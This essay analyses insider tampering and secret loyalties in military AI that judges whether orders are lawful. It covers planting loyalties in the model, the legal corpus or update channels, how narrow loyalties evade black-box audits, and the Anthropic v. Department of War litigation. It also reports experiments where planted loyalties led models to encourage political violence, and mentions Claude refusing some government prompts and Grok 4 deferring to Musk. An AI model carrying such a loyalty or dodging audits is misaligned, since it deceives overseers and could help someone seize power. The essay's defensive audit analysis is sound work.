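# Insider tampering and hidden loyalties in military AI that judges whether orders are lawful

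## What a legal-judgment component does and what tampering with it would mean

Soldiers in most armed forces must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly unlawful ones. As militaries hand more work to artificial intelligence, some researchers want to build a similar duty into the software. Before acting on an order, a military AI system would check whether the order is lawful and whether its sender has authority to give it. The legal-judgment component is the part that makes this check. In outline, it would be a language model that consults a library of statutes, orders and legal opinions (the legal corpus), and both would change through updates. Anyone who could alter the model, the corpus or the updates could bias the check in favour of a chosen person, and the rest of the system would still treat its answers as law.

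### The proposal that AI agents refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue for such a duty in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only producing text. They think these agents should follow instructions only within the bounds of the law. They fear the alternative, which they call an AI henchman, an agent loyal to its boss that weighs legal penalties against the gain and breaks the law whenever the gain is greater. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, points out that the idea rests on ordinary agency law, which has always assumed that a human agent keeps an independent duty to obey the law.

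O'Keefe and colleagues think AI henchmen would do the most harm in government, because the penalties that restrain human officials would not apply to them. If a human warden illegally withholds medicine from a prisoner, the prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil-rights statute. That statute allows suits only against "persons", so in a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, a prisoner under an AI warden might have nobody to sue.

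Their military example is set in 2032. A president who is losing a re-election race uses an AI adviser to order a team of cyber agents to kill the opponent. The agents hack the campaign's self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a duty to disobey that order, whether or not the courts could punish the president for giving it, but the agents in the story have no such duty.

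Language models can already read statutes, so O'Keefe and colleagues would have agents reason about the law as written rather than follow a hard-coded list of forbidden acts. In high-stakes government roles, they would deploy an agent only after it reached a minimum score on a test of law-following. They care far more about core criminal and constitutional law than about the whole statute book, and they leave open how much legal risk an agent may run. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) still describe the technology only as "plausibly desirable".

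*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why such tampering would matter in a military setting. Anyone who wants to seize a state by force today needs soldiers to cooperate, and in mature democracies they mostly will not. Fully autonomous forces would remove that obstacle without having to replace the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out. Davidson and co-authors name three things that would raise the risk: AI workforces openly loyal to one leader, AI systems secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access for a few people to the most powerful systems. They recommend, among other measures, training AI systems to follow the law, dividing control of military AI among several officials, buying it from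 several independent suppliers, auditing models for secret loyalties, and making security strict enough to hold against a company's own executives.

These recommendations partly conflict. A working legal check would block open loyalty to a leader, because the system would refuse the leader's unlawful orders, but it would also make secret loyalty more valuable. A plotter who can no longer demand obedience has a strong reason to corrupt the component that decides which orders to obey, and a tampered component that passes the entry test goes into service certified as lawful. In April 2025 Forethought judged that nobody could easily insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. A year later, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) described small research models built with secret loyalties, though planting one in a major developer's product while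 its staff are watching remains harder.

No government has announced a legal-judgment component, and no public source describes a fielded system that judges a commander's claim to office and passes or blocks orders accordingly. In late 2026, armed forces have general-purpose language models. US military staff use commercial ones through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal, and others run on classified networks, where some support targeting. Anthropic, one of the developers, has gone to court against the Pentagon in a dispute over the terms of supply. Forethought reported in 2025 that military AI was built only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for legality. However, a general-purpose model may still serve as an improvised legal-judgment component, for example if a duty officer asks a chatbot which of two officials is in charge and acts on the reply.

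### From order to answer

Suppose the defence secretary dies during a political crisis. Official A, the deputy, claims to be acting secretary under a standing order of succession. Official B claims the same post under a later presidential memorandum, which A's lawyers call defective. A orders a brigade into the capital, and B orders it to stay in barracks. An insider, meaning someone with authorised access to the system, its data or its update channel, wants the brigade's AI systems to side with A. The insider may be working for A or may merely prefer A, and A may not know about the insider's plan.

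A's order reaches the component as a message with a named sender and a cryptographic signature showing who sent it. The component first verifies the signature, which confirms that A sent the order but not that A is acting secretary. B also has working credentials, and both of their messages are genuine, so the component must determine who holds the office. Normally a register of office-holders would be enough, but here two people claim the same entry, and the component has to consult the law of succession.

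Software searches the legal corpus for the relevant statutes, the succession order, the memorandum, any opinions from government lawyers and the rules of engagement, and gives the model the passages it finds. The model may never consider anything the search misses. If somebody has removed B's memorandum from the corpus, or coded it as revoked, even an honest model will find for A and give sound reasons.

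The model then has to determine whether the memorandum is valid and whether it displaces the older order. Separately, it has to determine whether the command itself is lawful, since even a rightful secretary may have no power to send a brigade against a legislature. Finally, the component outputs "obey", "refuse" or "refer to a human".

On the facts as given, the sensible answer to both officials is probably "refer". The insider only has to turn that into "obey" when the order comes from A, or into "refuse" when it comes from B, and either answer will look like one that a reasonable lawyer might have given. The insider could also leave both answers alone and change the address that referrals go to, so that the human who settles the matter works for A. An assessor who examined only the model would miss that change.

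A deeper difficulty is deciding what the right answer would have been, which O'Keefe and colleagues treat as an open problem. An agent that relies on its own reading of the law may reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. An agent that predicts how a court would rule can draw on the court's authority, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a judge, and a brigade cannot wait for a ruling. In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, a power usually delegated through the attorney general to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law-following agent could ever refuse such an interpretation. If that office published an opinion in favour of A, a component built to follow the office's opinions would obey A without any tampering.

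Forethought considers some other rules for doubtful cases and finds a danger in each. Inferring what the drafters meant gives power to the drafters, predicting the verdict of an appointed committee gives power to the committee, and following the bare text rewards whoever finds a loophole. Forethought recommends searching for awkward cases, including absurd ones, before deployment and testing both the rules and the models against them. An assessor of tampering also needs the results, because nobody can show that the component departed from the plan unless someone wrote down beforehand how it should treat cases like A and B.

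### Hidden loyalty and the things that resemble it

A hidden loyalty is a deliberately implanted, undisclosed disposition to favour a particular person or body. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) say a model has a "secret loyalty" if it advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. They call that actor the principal, or more plainly, the beneficiary. In the running example, the beneficiary is A.

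Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes hidden loyalties by how broadly they activate and how broadly they act. Activation ranges from narrow, where a specific signal chosen by the attacker switches the loyalty on, to broad, where the model continually judges whether the moment is right. The model's response can also be narrow, limited to a single action fixed in advance, or broad, with the model choosing whatever would help its beneficiary most. A loyalty that is narrow in both respects might do nothing except answer "obey" when two people claim the same post and one of them is A. One that is broad in both might bias every legal summary the system writes for years, sometimes by leaving out an inconvenient precedent or delaying a referral.

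In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) ranked the broad kind of hidden loyalty as the most sophisticated form of tampering, above political bias and simple planted triggers. They judged that models at the time of writing lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on somebody's behalf in that way, though they might gain both soon. That is somewhat reassuring for systems that do many things, but much less so for a legal-judgment component, which gives one of three answers to one kind of question. A narrow hidden loyalty would be enough there, because a single wrong "obey" at a critical moment could decide which official commands the brigade.

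The narrow kind also resembles a backdoor, a planted behaviour that a fixed trigger sets off. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the two by what the attacker specifies. The attacker settles both the trigger and the response of a backdoor during training, but a loyalty requires only a goal, and the model works out what would serve it. Some established detection methods reconstruct a trigger from the shortcut it leaves in the model's decisions, and a model that relies on its own judgment may have no such shortcut. However, defenders can list the plausible beneficiaries of a loyalty, who are very few in a succession dispute, and check each one, whereas a trigger could be almost any string of characters.

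It is less clear how hard a loyalty is to plant. The essay argued that it should take more training data than a backdoor, because the model must learn to pursue somebody's interests in situations the attacker never described. A reader objected that a large model already knows who the major political actors are, what they want and how a covert supporter would behave, so little remains to teach. The author agreed that the model has this knowledge but maintained that a lasting disposition to act on it is harder to train in, and said that how much harder is an open empirical question. The objection is strongest for a beneficiary as prominent as A.

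An answer that favours A is not always a sign of either, because models also make ordinary mistakes. O'Keefe and colleagues cite LegalBench, a 2023 set of legal reasoning tests, on which GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, while the models tested recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Newer models are much stronger, but any remaining errors help an insider avoid detection, since a single bad answer in A's favour could be an ordinary mistake. A pattern of such answers is stronger evidence. Ordinary mistakes should favour B about as often as A, and they should not keep favouring the same official when an assessor swaps the two names and leaves the facts unchanged.

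Even a pattern does not prove that anyone intended it. In July 2025 users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it looked up Musk's stated opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from information the model had about its maker. On that account Grok 4 had no hidden loyalty, because nobody had put one there, but it behaved much as a model with one would, showing undisclosed deference to a named individual on contested questions. Users could spot this because Grok 4 displayed its searches. A legal-judgment component that quietly gave extra weight to papers from A's office would be just as dangerous to the brigade whether an insider had trained it to do so or the tendency had arisen without anyone intending it. The cause would still matter to an investigator, because only deliberate tampering implies a culprit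 who may still have access.

Open favouritism is a separate case. Suppose the president issues an instruction that all military systems are to treat A as acting secretary, and technicians install it through the usual route. The instruction may be unlawful, and a good component perhaps ought to resist it. But legislators, judges and officers can see it and contest it, so Kwon and colleagues leave declared loyalties to governance and public scrutiny and reserve technical detection for undeclared ones. Whether a loyalty is declared or undeclared depends on who knows about it. An instruction with a signature and a file number is still hidden if it circulates only among A's own staff, under a secrecy marking that keeps it from auditors.

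A disputed reading of the law is probably the hardest of these to tell from tampering. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether a later memorandum overrides a standing succession order, and a component that always prefers the standing order will side with A. It should then side with whoever is deputy, including someone the insider would like to see lose, and an assessor can construct and test such a case. But an insider with legal training might choose the doctrine because A happens to be the deputy this year. The component would then be consistent, and no test of its answers would reveal a motive. Any evidence would be in the record of who proposed the reading, when, and who agreed to it.

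### Weights, hashes and signatures

Part of that record concerns files, including the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. A large model has many billions of weights, and programmers can't read them the way they can read a line of ordinary code and see that it favours A. Banerjee and Aarne therefore expect tampering with learned behaviour to be harder to uncover than altered code. Anyone can still check whether the weights have changed by using a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. Forethought recommends computing the hash immediately after training, storing it in several safe places and comparing it regularly with the model in use. Several copies are needed because an insider who can replace both the weights and the only stored hash can make them match. A digital signature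 also shows whose key approved the file. The holder of a secret key uses it to sign the hash of one exact file, and anyone with the corresponding public key can confirm that this key approved it. The same technique works for a statute in the legal corpus or an update on its way to a deployed system. Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the file had already been tampered with when it was hashed or signed. If an insider planted a loyalty to A during training, both will match the tampered weights. An insider who holds a signing key, or who can get a key holder to sign without looking, can also get a tampered file approved without breaking the cryptography.

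## Mapping who can alter the system

Because hashes and signatures leave that gap, an assessor who suspects that someone has biased the legal-judgment component starts by writing an access map, which records who could have changed each part of the system, when, and what trace the change would have left.

The map is a guide to insider risk, the chance that someone will use their legitimate access to bias the component's answers. That person may act alone, on orders or under pressure, and may not know what the change is for. An administrator might, for example, install a file that biases the answers because a trusted colleague called it routine. The map also helps with outsiders who steal an administrator's password, because they can make any change the administrator can.

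### Building the map

The easiest way to start is to work backwards from one answer. Suppose the component has answered "obey" to A's order to send the brigade into the capital. That answer depended on the weights, on the documents the search software found in the legal corpus, and on the instructions, which are the standing text and settings that determine how the model treats doubtful cases and where it sends referrals. It also depended on which version of each was last installed. For each item, the assessor asks who can write it, who can approve it, who can install it and who can choose between versions.

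Access permissions on the computers show only some of the people who can alter the system, and they may not match the organisation chart. A junior engineer at the hosting company may hold an emergency account that can overwrite anything, while the general who formally owns the system can't log in. The general can still order somebody else to make a change, so a map based only on login permissions would omit one of the people with the most power over the system.

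The assessor also has to find out which log would show each change, who keeps that log, and whether the person making the change could edit the log. The assessor can test the logging by asking an administrator to make a harmless change, such as adding a comment to a settings file, and checking whether it appears where it should.

The table below lists who can alter the system in an arrangement like the American one, where a private developer trains the model, contractors integrate and host it, and the military runs it. An assessor should expect to find similar entries and would then have to confirm them.

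| | Weights | Legal corpus | Instructions | Update channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer's staff** | Train in a hidden loyalty before delivery. *Record:* training data, code history and logs, all in the developer's hands. | No direct access, but they choose which legal texts the model learns from. *Record:* the list of training data. | Write the default instructions that come with the model. *Record:* file history and release notes. | Put a tampered version into an official release. *Record:* a hash and signature, both of which will match. |
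| **Contractors who integrate and host** | Run a different or altered file. *Record:* a hash that no longer matches, if someone compares it. | Adjust the search software so that it misses a document. *Record:* code history and search logs. | Edit the standing text or the referral address. *Record:* a settings log, perhaps on the contractor's own servers. | Delay or replace an update on its way. *Record:* delivery and installation logs. |
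| **Military administrators** | Choose which approved version runs, or go back to an old one. *Record:* the installation log. | Add or remove documents, or recode them as revoked. *Record:* the corpus's edit history. | Change settings and users' permissions. *Record:* an administrator's log, which the same person may be able to edit. | Install an update or skip it. *Record:* the approval request and installation log. |
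| **Government lawyers** | No direct access, but they may write the model answers used in training and testing. *Record:* drafts and sign-offs. | Issue an opinion, or declare a document void. *Record:* a signed and dated opinion. | Draft the rules for doubtful cases. *Record:* drafts and comments from other offices. | Certify that a legal change is urgent. *Record:* the certificate. |
| **Senior officials** | Choose or exclude a supplier, or order a retrained model. *Record:* the contract file and any written determination. | Sign orders and memoranda that enter the corpus as law. *Record:* the signed text, though perhaps in restricted circulation. | Direct the system to treat a named person as office-holder. *Record:* a directive, or nothing if the order was oral. | Waive a test or order an emergency installation. *Record:* the waiver, if anyone wrote it down. |

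The most worrying entries are those where the people who could make a change also keep the only record of it. This is true of the developer's staff for the weights, and may be true of a hosting company for the instructions. Sending a second copy of those logs elsewhere as the system writes them would help a good deal. The danger is also greater than the table shows when one organisation fills two rows. If the developer also hosts the model, it keeps the installation log that should expose any file it has switched.

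Choosing between two untampered versions of a system can change what it does. In 2025, Claude, Anthropic's language model, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was running the general commercial version instead of the one built for government, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court saw no sign that anyone had introduced the refusals maliciously or even carelessly. But an administrator who knew that one approved version tended to favour A and another did not could deliberately change the system's behaviour by choosing between them, without altering any file.

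### Breaking a procedure and using one

Suppose an engineer at the hosting company wants A to win and replaces the weights without approval. This breaks procedure, so it should leave evidence. The hash of the new weights won't match the stored one, or the log will show an unapproved installation or contain a gap. An assessor with complete records that the engineer couldn't edit has a good chance of finding the change, though possibly after the brigade has moved.

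An official can reach the same result without creating any discrepancy between records. Suppose A's staff ask the department's lawyers for an opinion on B's memorandum, and the lawyers write that it has no legal force. A clerk recodes the memorandum as revoked. An administrator runs the usual tests and installs the corrected corpus with all the required signatures. The component's judgments now favor A, and an auditor who checks whether everyone followed the procedures will find nothing wrong.

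This may not be tampering, since the opinion could be correct. That depends on whether the lawyers believed it and would have written the same thing about a memorandum that helped A, which no log records. An assessor shouldn't try to settle the legal question, but can look at the order of events and at who took part. It would be suspicious if the request had named the desired conclusion before anyone did the analysis, if a different office would normally have written the opinion, if the usual consultation had not taken place, or if only A's circle had been able to read the opinion.

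Hashes, signatures and logs work well against the engineer but are close to useless on their own against the official. They may even do harm in the official's case by making a contested decision look like a technical fact. Rules about who must agree to a change and who gets to see it are more likely to help there.

### The government's fear of its supplier

The fullest public record on whether a supplier can alter a deployed military model comes from *Anthropic v. Department of War*, a dispute that began in February 2026. (The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.) Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted the contract to allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and in early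 March Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which define that phrase differently. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it, at any stage from design to maintenance, to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It also lists sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, but it adds data extraction and says "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

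The government made its technical case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned that the model could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic fed it new data. Because nobody can see inside such a model, he wrote, a new version might include a supplier's change that the department had not approved and would struggle to detect. He added that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

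The first of these fears is the most dramatic, since a supplier with a remote switch could stop a brigade. The last is the closest to a hidden loyalty, and it requires no connection between the supplier and the battlefield.

Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The company hands a finished model to the department or to a main contractor and has no further role in deployment. The model file does not change once in place, so the model cannot drift. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, switch it off or read what users type. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The two forbidden uses were banned only by contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing the ban.

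### What the San Francisco court found

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case under the older statute, ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" access after delivery.

The word "undisputedly" reflects that Judge Lin decided the case without a trial, on the ground that the parties did not disagree about the material facts. No independent engineer examined the system in detail. The finding rests on the company's own sworn account, which the government chose not to contradict. That account is still good evidence, because the department runs the systems, badly wanted to win, and was auditing its Anthropic software for malicious intrusions, yet reported none to the court. Its lawyers also relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing for one of their arguments.

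The government also changed its position during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A second declaration a week later dropped that claim and covered only the risk in new versions. By the summer the department's lawyers argued that real-time access had never been its true concern, and that the danger was "model poisoning", in which a supplier delivers a new version with something harmful trained into it.

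The order also describes how Claude is updated. Programmers cannot patch it as they would ordinary software, so Anthropic trains a whole new model to replace it. The department and the cloud companies that host the model then run security tests and their own evaluations. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with an established baseline and with what people would say. Anthropic responds to feedback but neither runs nor supervises these tests. The new model goes into service only after the department approves it.

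On an access map, this removes the developer's staff from the update channel once the file is in service, and makes the department's approval the last chance to stop a bad version. Everyone else stays on the map. The parties argued about what Anthropic could reach, and had no reason to address whether an employee of the cloud company or an administrator inside the department could switch the file, edit the instructions or recode a document in a legal corpus. An assessor who cited the ruling as proof that nobody can alter a deployed model would claim far more than Judge Lin found.

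The finding also applies only to models on national security systems. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, so the supplier has more influence over it during use. A duty officer who improvised a check of an order's lawfulness on a commercial chatbot would need a different map of who can alter the system.

### Changes made before delivery

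The department was right that a supplier does not need remote access. Someone can train a model to behave differently in a crisis before it is delivered, and the file need not change afterwards because it already contains the activation condition. If an insider at the developer has trained the component to favour A, an order sent through the proper channel under A's name could activate that loyalty without any signal from outside.

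Judge Lin wrote in the order that the government offered nothing to counter Anthropic's evidence that the existing tests would catch vulnerabilities. The judge also wrote that many defence technology vendors could, if they wished, use an update to try to slip in unwanted functions undetected. These statements are in some tension, and I put more weight on the second.

The first records only who failed to produce evidence in a lawsuit, but an assessor needs to know whether the tests work. The tests described in the order consist of prompts and answers, and audits of that kind failed to detect narrow loyalties in the small research models Lamerton and Roger described.

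The government's best argument is that Anthropic had a motive as well as this opportunity. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow particular values, as an ordinary part of making the model, and it had firm views about two things the military might want to do. A planner could reasonably wonder whether the next version would reliably do them, whatever the contract said. Michael also declared that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, which sided with the government, Joel Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty simply by reserving control over lawful military uses. That argument doesn't depend on evidence of planned sabotage, because a commander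 who can't be sure a tool will work has to plan for the possibility that it won't.

Anthropic's best answer is that the department controls every point at which a new version could enter its systems. The department tests each version and can reject it and keep the old one, so a supplier cannot force a change. Anthropic had also stated its limits openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. The department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had recorded no supply chain concern about it before March. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so replacing Anthropic would give the next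 developer the same opportunity to tamper.

These arguments mostly address different questions. The government is right about opportunity, and Anthropic is right that nothing in the public record shows an intention to use it. An access map records opportunity, so the entry for the developer's staff and the weights has to stay on it, whether the developer is Anthropic or a company that replaces it. The map should also name the staff who can influence training. The litigation treated Anthropic as a single actor, but one employee could create a hidden loyalty against the wishes of the company's leaders.

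### The D.C. Circuit and the meaning of "manipulate"

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the government under the 2018 act. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Rao, and Judge Henderson dissented. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that the department excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk in the continued use of Claude, according to a news report, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

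Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word must imply ill intent because the act was meant for hostile states and other bad actors. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, quotes the majority's view that what counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*".

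The wording gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" next to only one item in the list, and a person can extract data for all sorts of reasons. On the other hand, a catch-all phrase at the end of a list that opens with sabotage would usually take some of its meaning from what comes before. Henderson read it that way. The dissent concluded that Congress had aimed the act at "nefarious actors" who subvert systems on purpose and by deception, and at the hearing in May Henderson had already said there was no evidence of malice, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a widely accessible case summary, has the dissent backwards, as an argument that Anthropic did meet the definition.)

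The majority's reading makes remote access much less important. On Henderson's account, a contractor counts as a manipulator once it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department finds unreasonably restrictive. If so, the ruling is compatible with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic has no way into a deployed model, and it is not evidence that the company has one. The label "supply chain risk" has also become less informative for an assessor. Judge Lin read the label in the older statute as referring to covert subversion, including tampering that could plant a hidden loyalty, but the majority read the 2018 act as also allowing the label for a company that says openly what it will not allow.

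Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different sort of threat. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, and the exclusion under the 2018 act stands until the court acts. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three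 major cases since 2018.

### Excluding a supplier as a way to change the model

The access map should also include the power both statutes give senior officials to exclude suppliers. An official who replaces one supplier with another replaces all the weights at once, without touching a file or breaking into anything. The statutes focus on risks from companies and do little about a secretary who is the insider. In the running example, A and B are contesting that office, so whichever of them the procurement staff recognise could remove the supplier whose component had favoured the other.

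This method would be slow. The department gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, while a succession crisis might last only a weekend. An official would have to use the power well before a crisis, when the reasons for using it would look like ordinary procurement concerns.

The older statute is meant to guard against misuse by requiring the secretary, before excluding a company, to consult procurement officials, determine in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and explain to congressional committees which ones the department considered. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Judge Lin checked the Anthropic designation against these requirements and found that the letters to Congress discussed no milder measures. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract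 at the time. His memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation it was supposed to justify. The Northern District of California concluded from this sequence, and from the friendly email that followed, that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

Judge Lin compared the dates, checked who wrote what, and looked for any missing required step. An assessor would need the same method to investigate an official who acts through a lawful-looking procedure, although nobody in this case accused the department of tampering with a model. The method worked because the statute required specific documents and a court could make the government produce them. The D.C. Circuit still upheld the parallel exclusion a month later, deferring more to the department's judgement on national security. An assessor inside the military would have less authority than either court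 and should expect such findings to remain in dispute.

The rehearing could directly affect components that judge whether orders are lawful. Suppose a supplier's component refuses an order it judges unlawful, and the secretary disagrees. If "deny" means only declining to allow something, the secretary might argue that the refusal makes the supplier a supply chain risk. No court has considered this argument, and it would be weaker if the department had asked for the check. It would fail on Henderson's reading, because openly refusing an order, as the designers said the component would, is not deception.

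## Testing the finished model for a hidden loyalty

The assessor has to look for a hidden loyalty in the model itself, because hashes, signatures and logs would not expose one that someone at the developer trained in before delivery. In a black-box test, the assessor uses only the model's inputs and outputs, writing a dispute and reading the answer. In a white-box test, the assessor also examines the weights, or the activity inside the model while it works on the dispute.

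No public source describes a confirmed hidden loyalty in a military model, so the evidence on these tests comes from experiments. Researchers plant a behaviour in a model, have auditors examine the model, and count how often the auditors find the behaviour.

### An experiment with planted loyalties

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger published the experiment closest to the case of A and B. They planted a loyalty to one politician in three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with about 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The loyalty activated when a user had extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician. The model then encouraged the user, even towards political violence, but it behaved like an ordinary assistant with everyone else.

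The small, medium and large models showed the loyalty in 70.0, 69.5 and 70.0 percent of 200 test conversations when the condition held. They showed it in at most 2.5 percent when the condition was missing, and in at most one conversation in 100 when a different politician stood to gain. In everyday chats, the altered models' answers were very close to the original models' answers, so a general quality test would have found almost nothing.

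Lamerton and Roger then audited the model at five levels of knowledge, trying five fixed black-box tests at each level. They asked the model outright about its loyalty, wrote the start of its answer, wrote the start of a supposedly private note, removed the chat format, or let the model write both sides of a conversation. They also ran Petri, an automated auditing agent from 2025 that improvises whole conversations with the model.

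| Level | What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate of any fixed test | Petri's automated audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No reliable difference from unaltered models |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No reliable difference |
| 3 | The activation condition as well | 0% | No reliable difference |
| 4 | The beneficiary, but not the condition | 17% | No reliable difference |
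| 5 | Both | 33% | Loyalty appeared in 40 to 50% of audits |

The 17 percent is five answers out of 30, all from asking the 7-billion-weight model directly. Detection at level 4 averaged between 3 and 6 percent across the five tests. Each zero also rests on 30 answers, so a test that works 11 percent of the time could still plausibly have scored zero.

Knowing the beneficiary helped the auditors more than knowing the activation condition. At level 3 they knew the condition and still found nothing. This is fairly good news for an assessor of the legal-judgment component, who already has a short list of beneficiaries and can guess that the dispute itself is the condition, and so can start somewhere between levels 4 and 5.

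However, models under pressure often invent hidden loyalties to satisfy the questioner, so Lamerton and Roger counted a confession only if it matched the loyalty they had planted. They checked by hand all 106 answers that an automated judge had flagged, and threw out 35. A real assessor would not know which loyalty, if any, had been planted, and might not know which confessions to throw out.

The level 5 audits also showed the risk of false alarms. The unaltered version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its audits, compared with 40 percent for the altered version. An assessor who had tested only the altered version might have attributed the whole 40 percent to tampering. Swapping the beneficiary for other politicians worked better as a control. On the 7-billion-weight model, the fixed tests at level 5 detected loyalty to the real beneficiary in 18 percent of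 answers, and to four other politicians in only 4 to 8 percent. At level 4, the same swap in Petri's audits showed nothing because the loyalty hardly ever activated.

Lamerton and Roger also had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, inspect the training data, which worked better than questioning the finished model. They built three further versions, with planted conversations making up 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 percent of the data. The loyalty still activated in 55.5 to 64.5 percent of test conversations, but Petri brought it out in only 3 of 300 audits. Haiku rated 100 random conversations from each data set for how worrying they were. Of the conversations with the top rating, 5 of 7 from the first set were planted, as were 3 of 5 from the second and 1 of 3 from the third. Finding even one planted conversation would justify an investigation. But the 100 conversations from the first set should have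 included about 12 planted ones, so the top rating probably caught fewer than half. An insider may also be able to write data that passes inspection entirely.

Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that their samples were small and that they ran no white-box tests. The loyalty was also so narrow that it activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in their own, though they think a well-resourced attacker could fix that. A hidden loyalty would be harder to spot in the component than in a chatbot that urges violence, because a planted "obey" looks like an ordinary answer. But the component would be easier to test, because an assessor can put the same narrow question to it thousands of times and compare the answers.

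### Audits that succeeded more often

Auditors have done better in other experiments. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model whose objective was to exploit known errors in the scoring system that developers use to train such models. The teams knew nothing about this objective, but three of them found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send prompts and read the replies.

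This doesn't contradict Lamerton and Roger. The objective in the 2025 experiment affected many kinds of ordinary answers, so the teams had evidence of it almost wherever they looked. A loyalty triggered only by one kind of crisis doesn't affect ordinary answers. Direct questioning was weak across the experiments, and by Lamerton and Roger's account it never worked in the 2025 study under realistic conditions.

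A larger comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI investigator, again Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58 percent with the best tool, in which a second model wrote varied opening texts for the tested model to continue.

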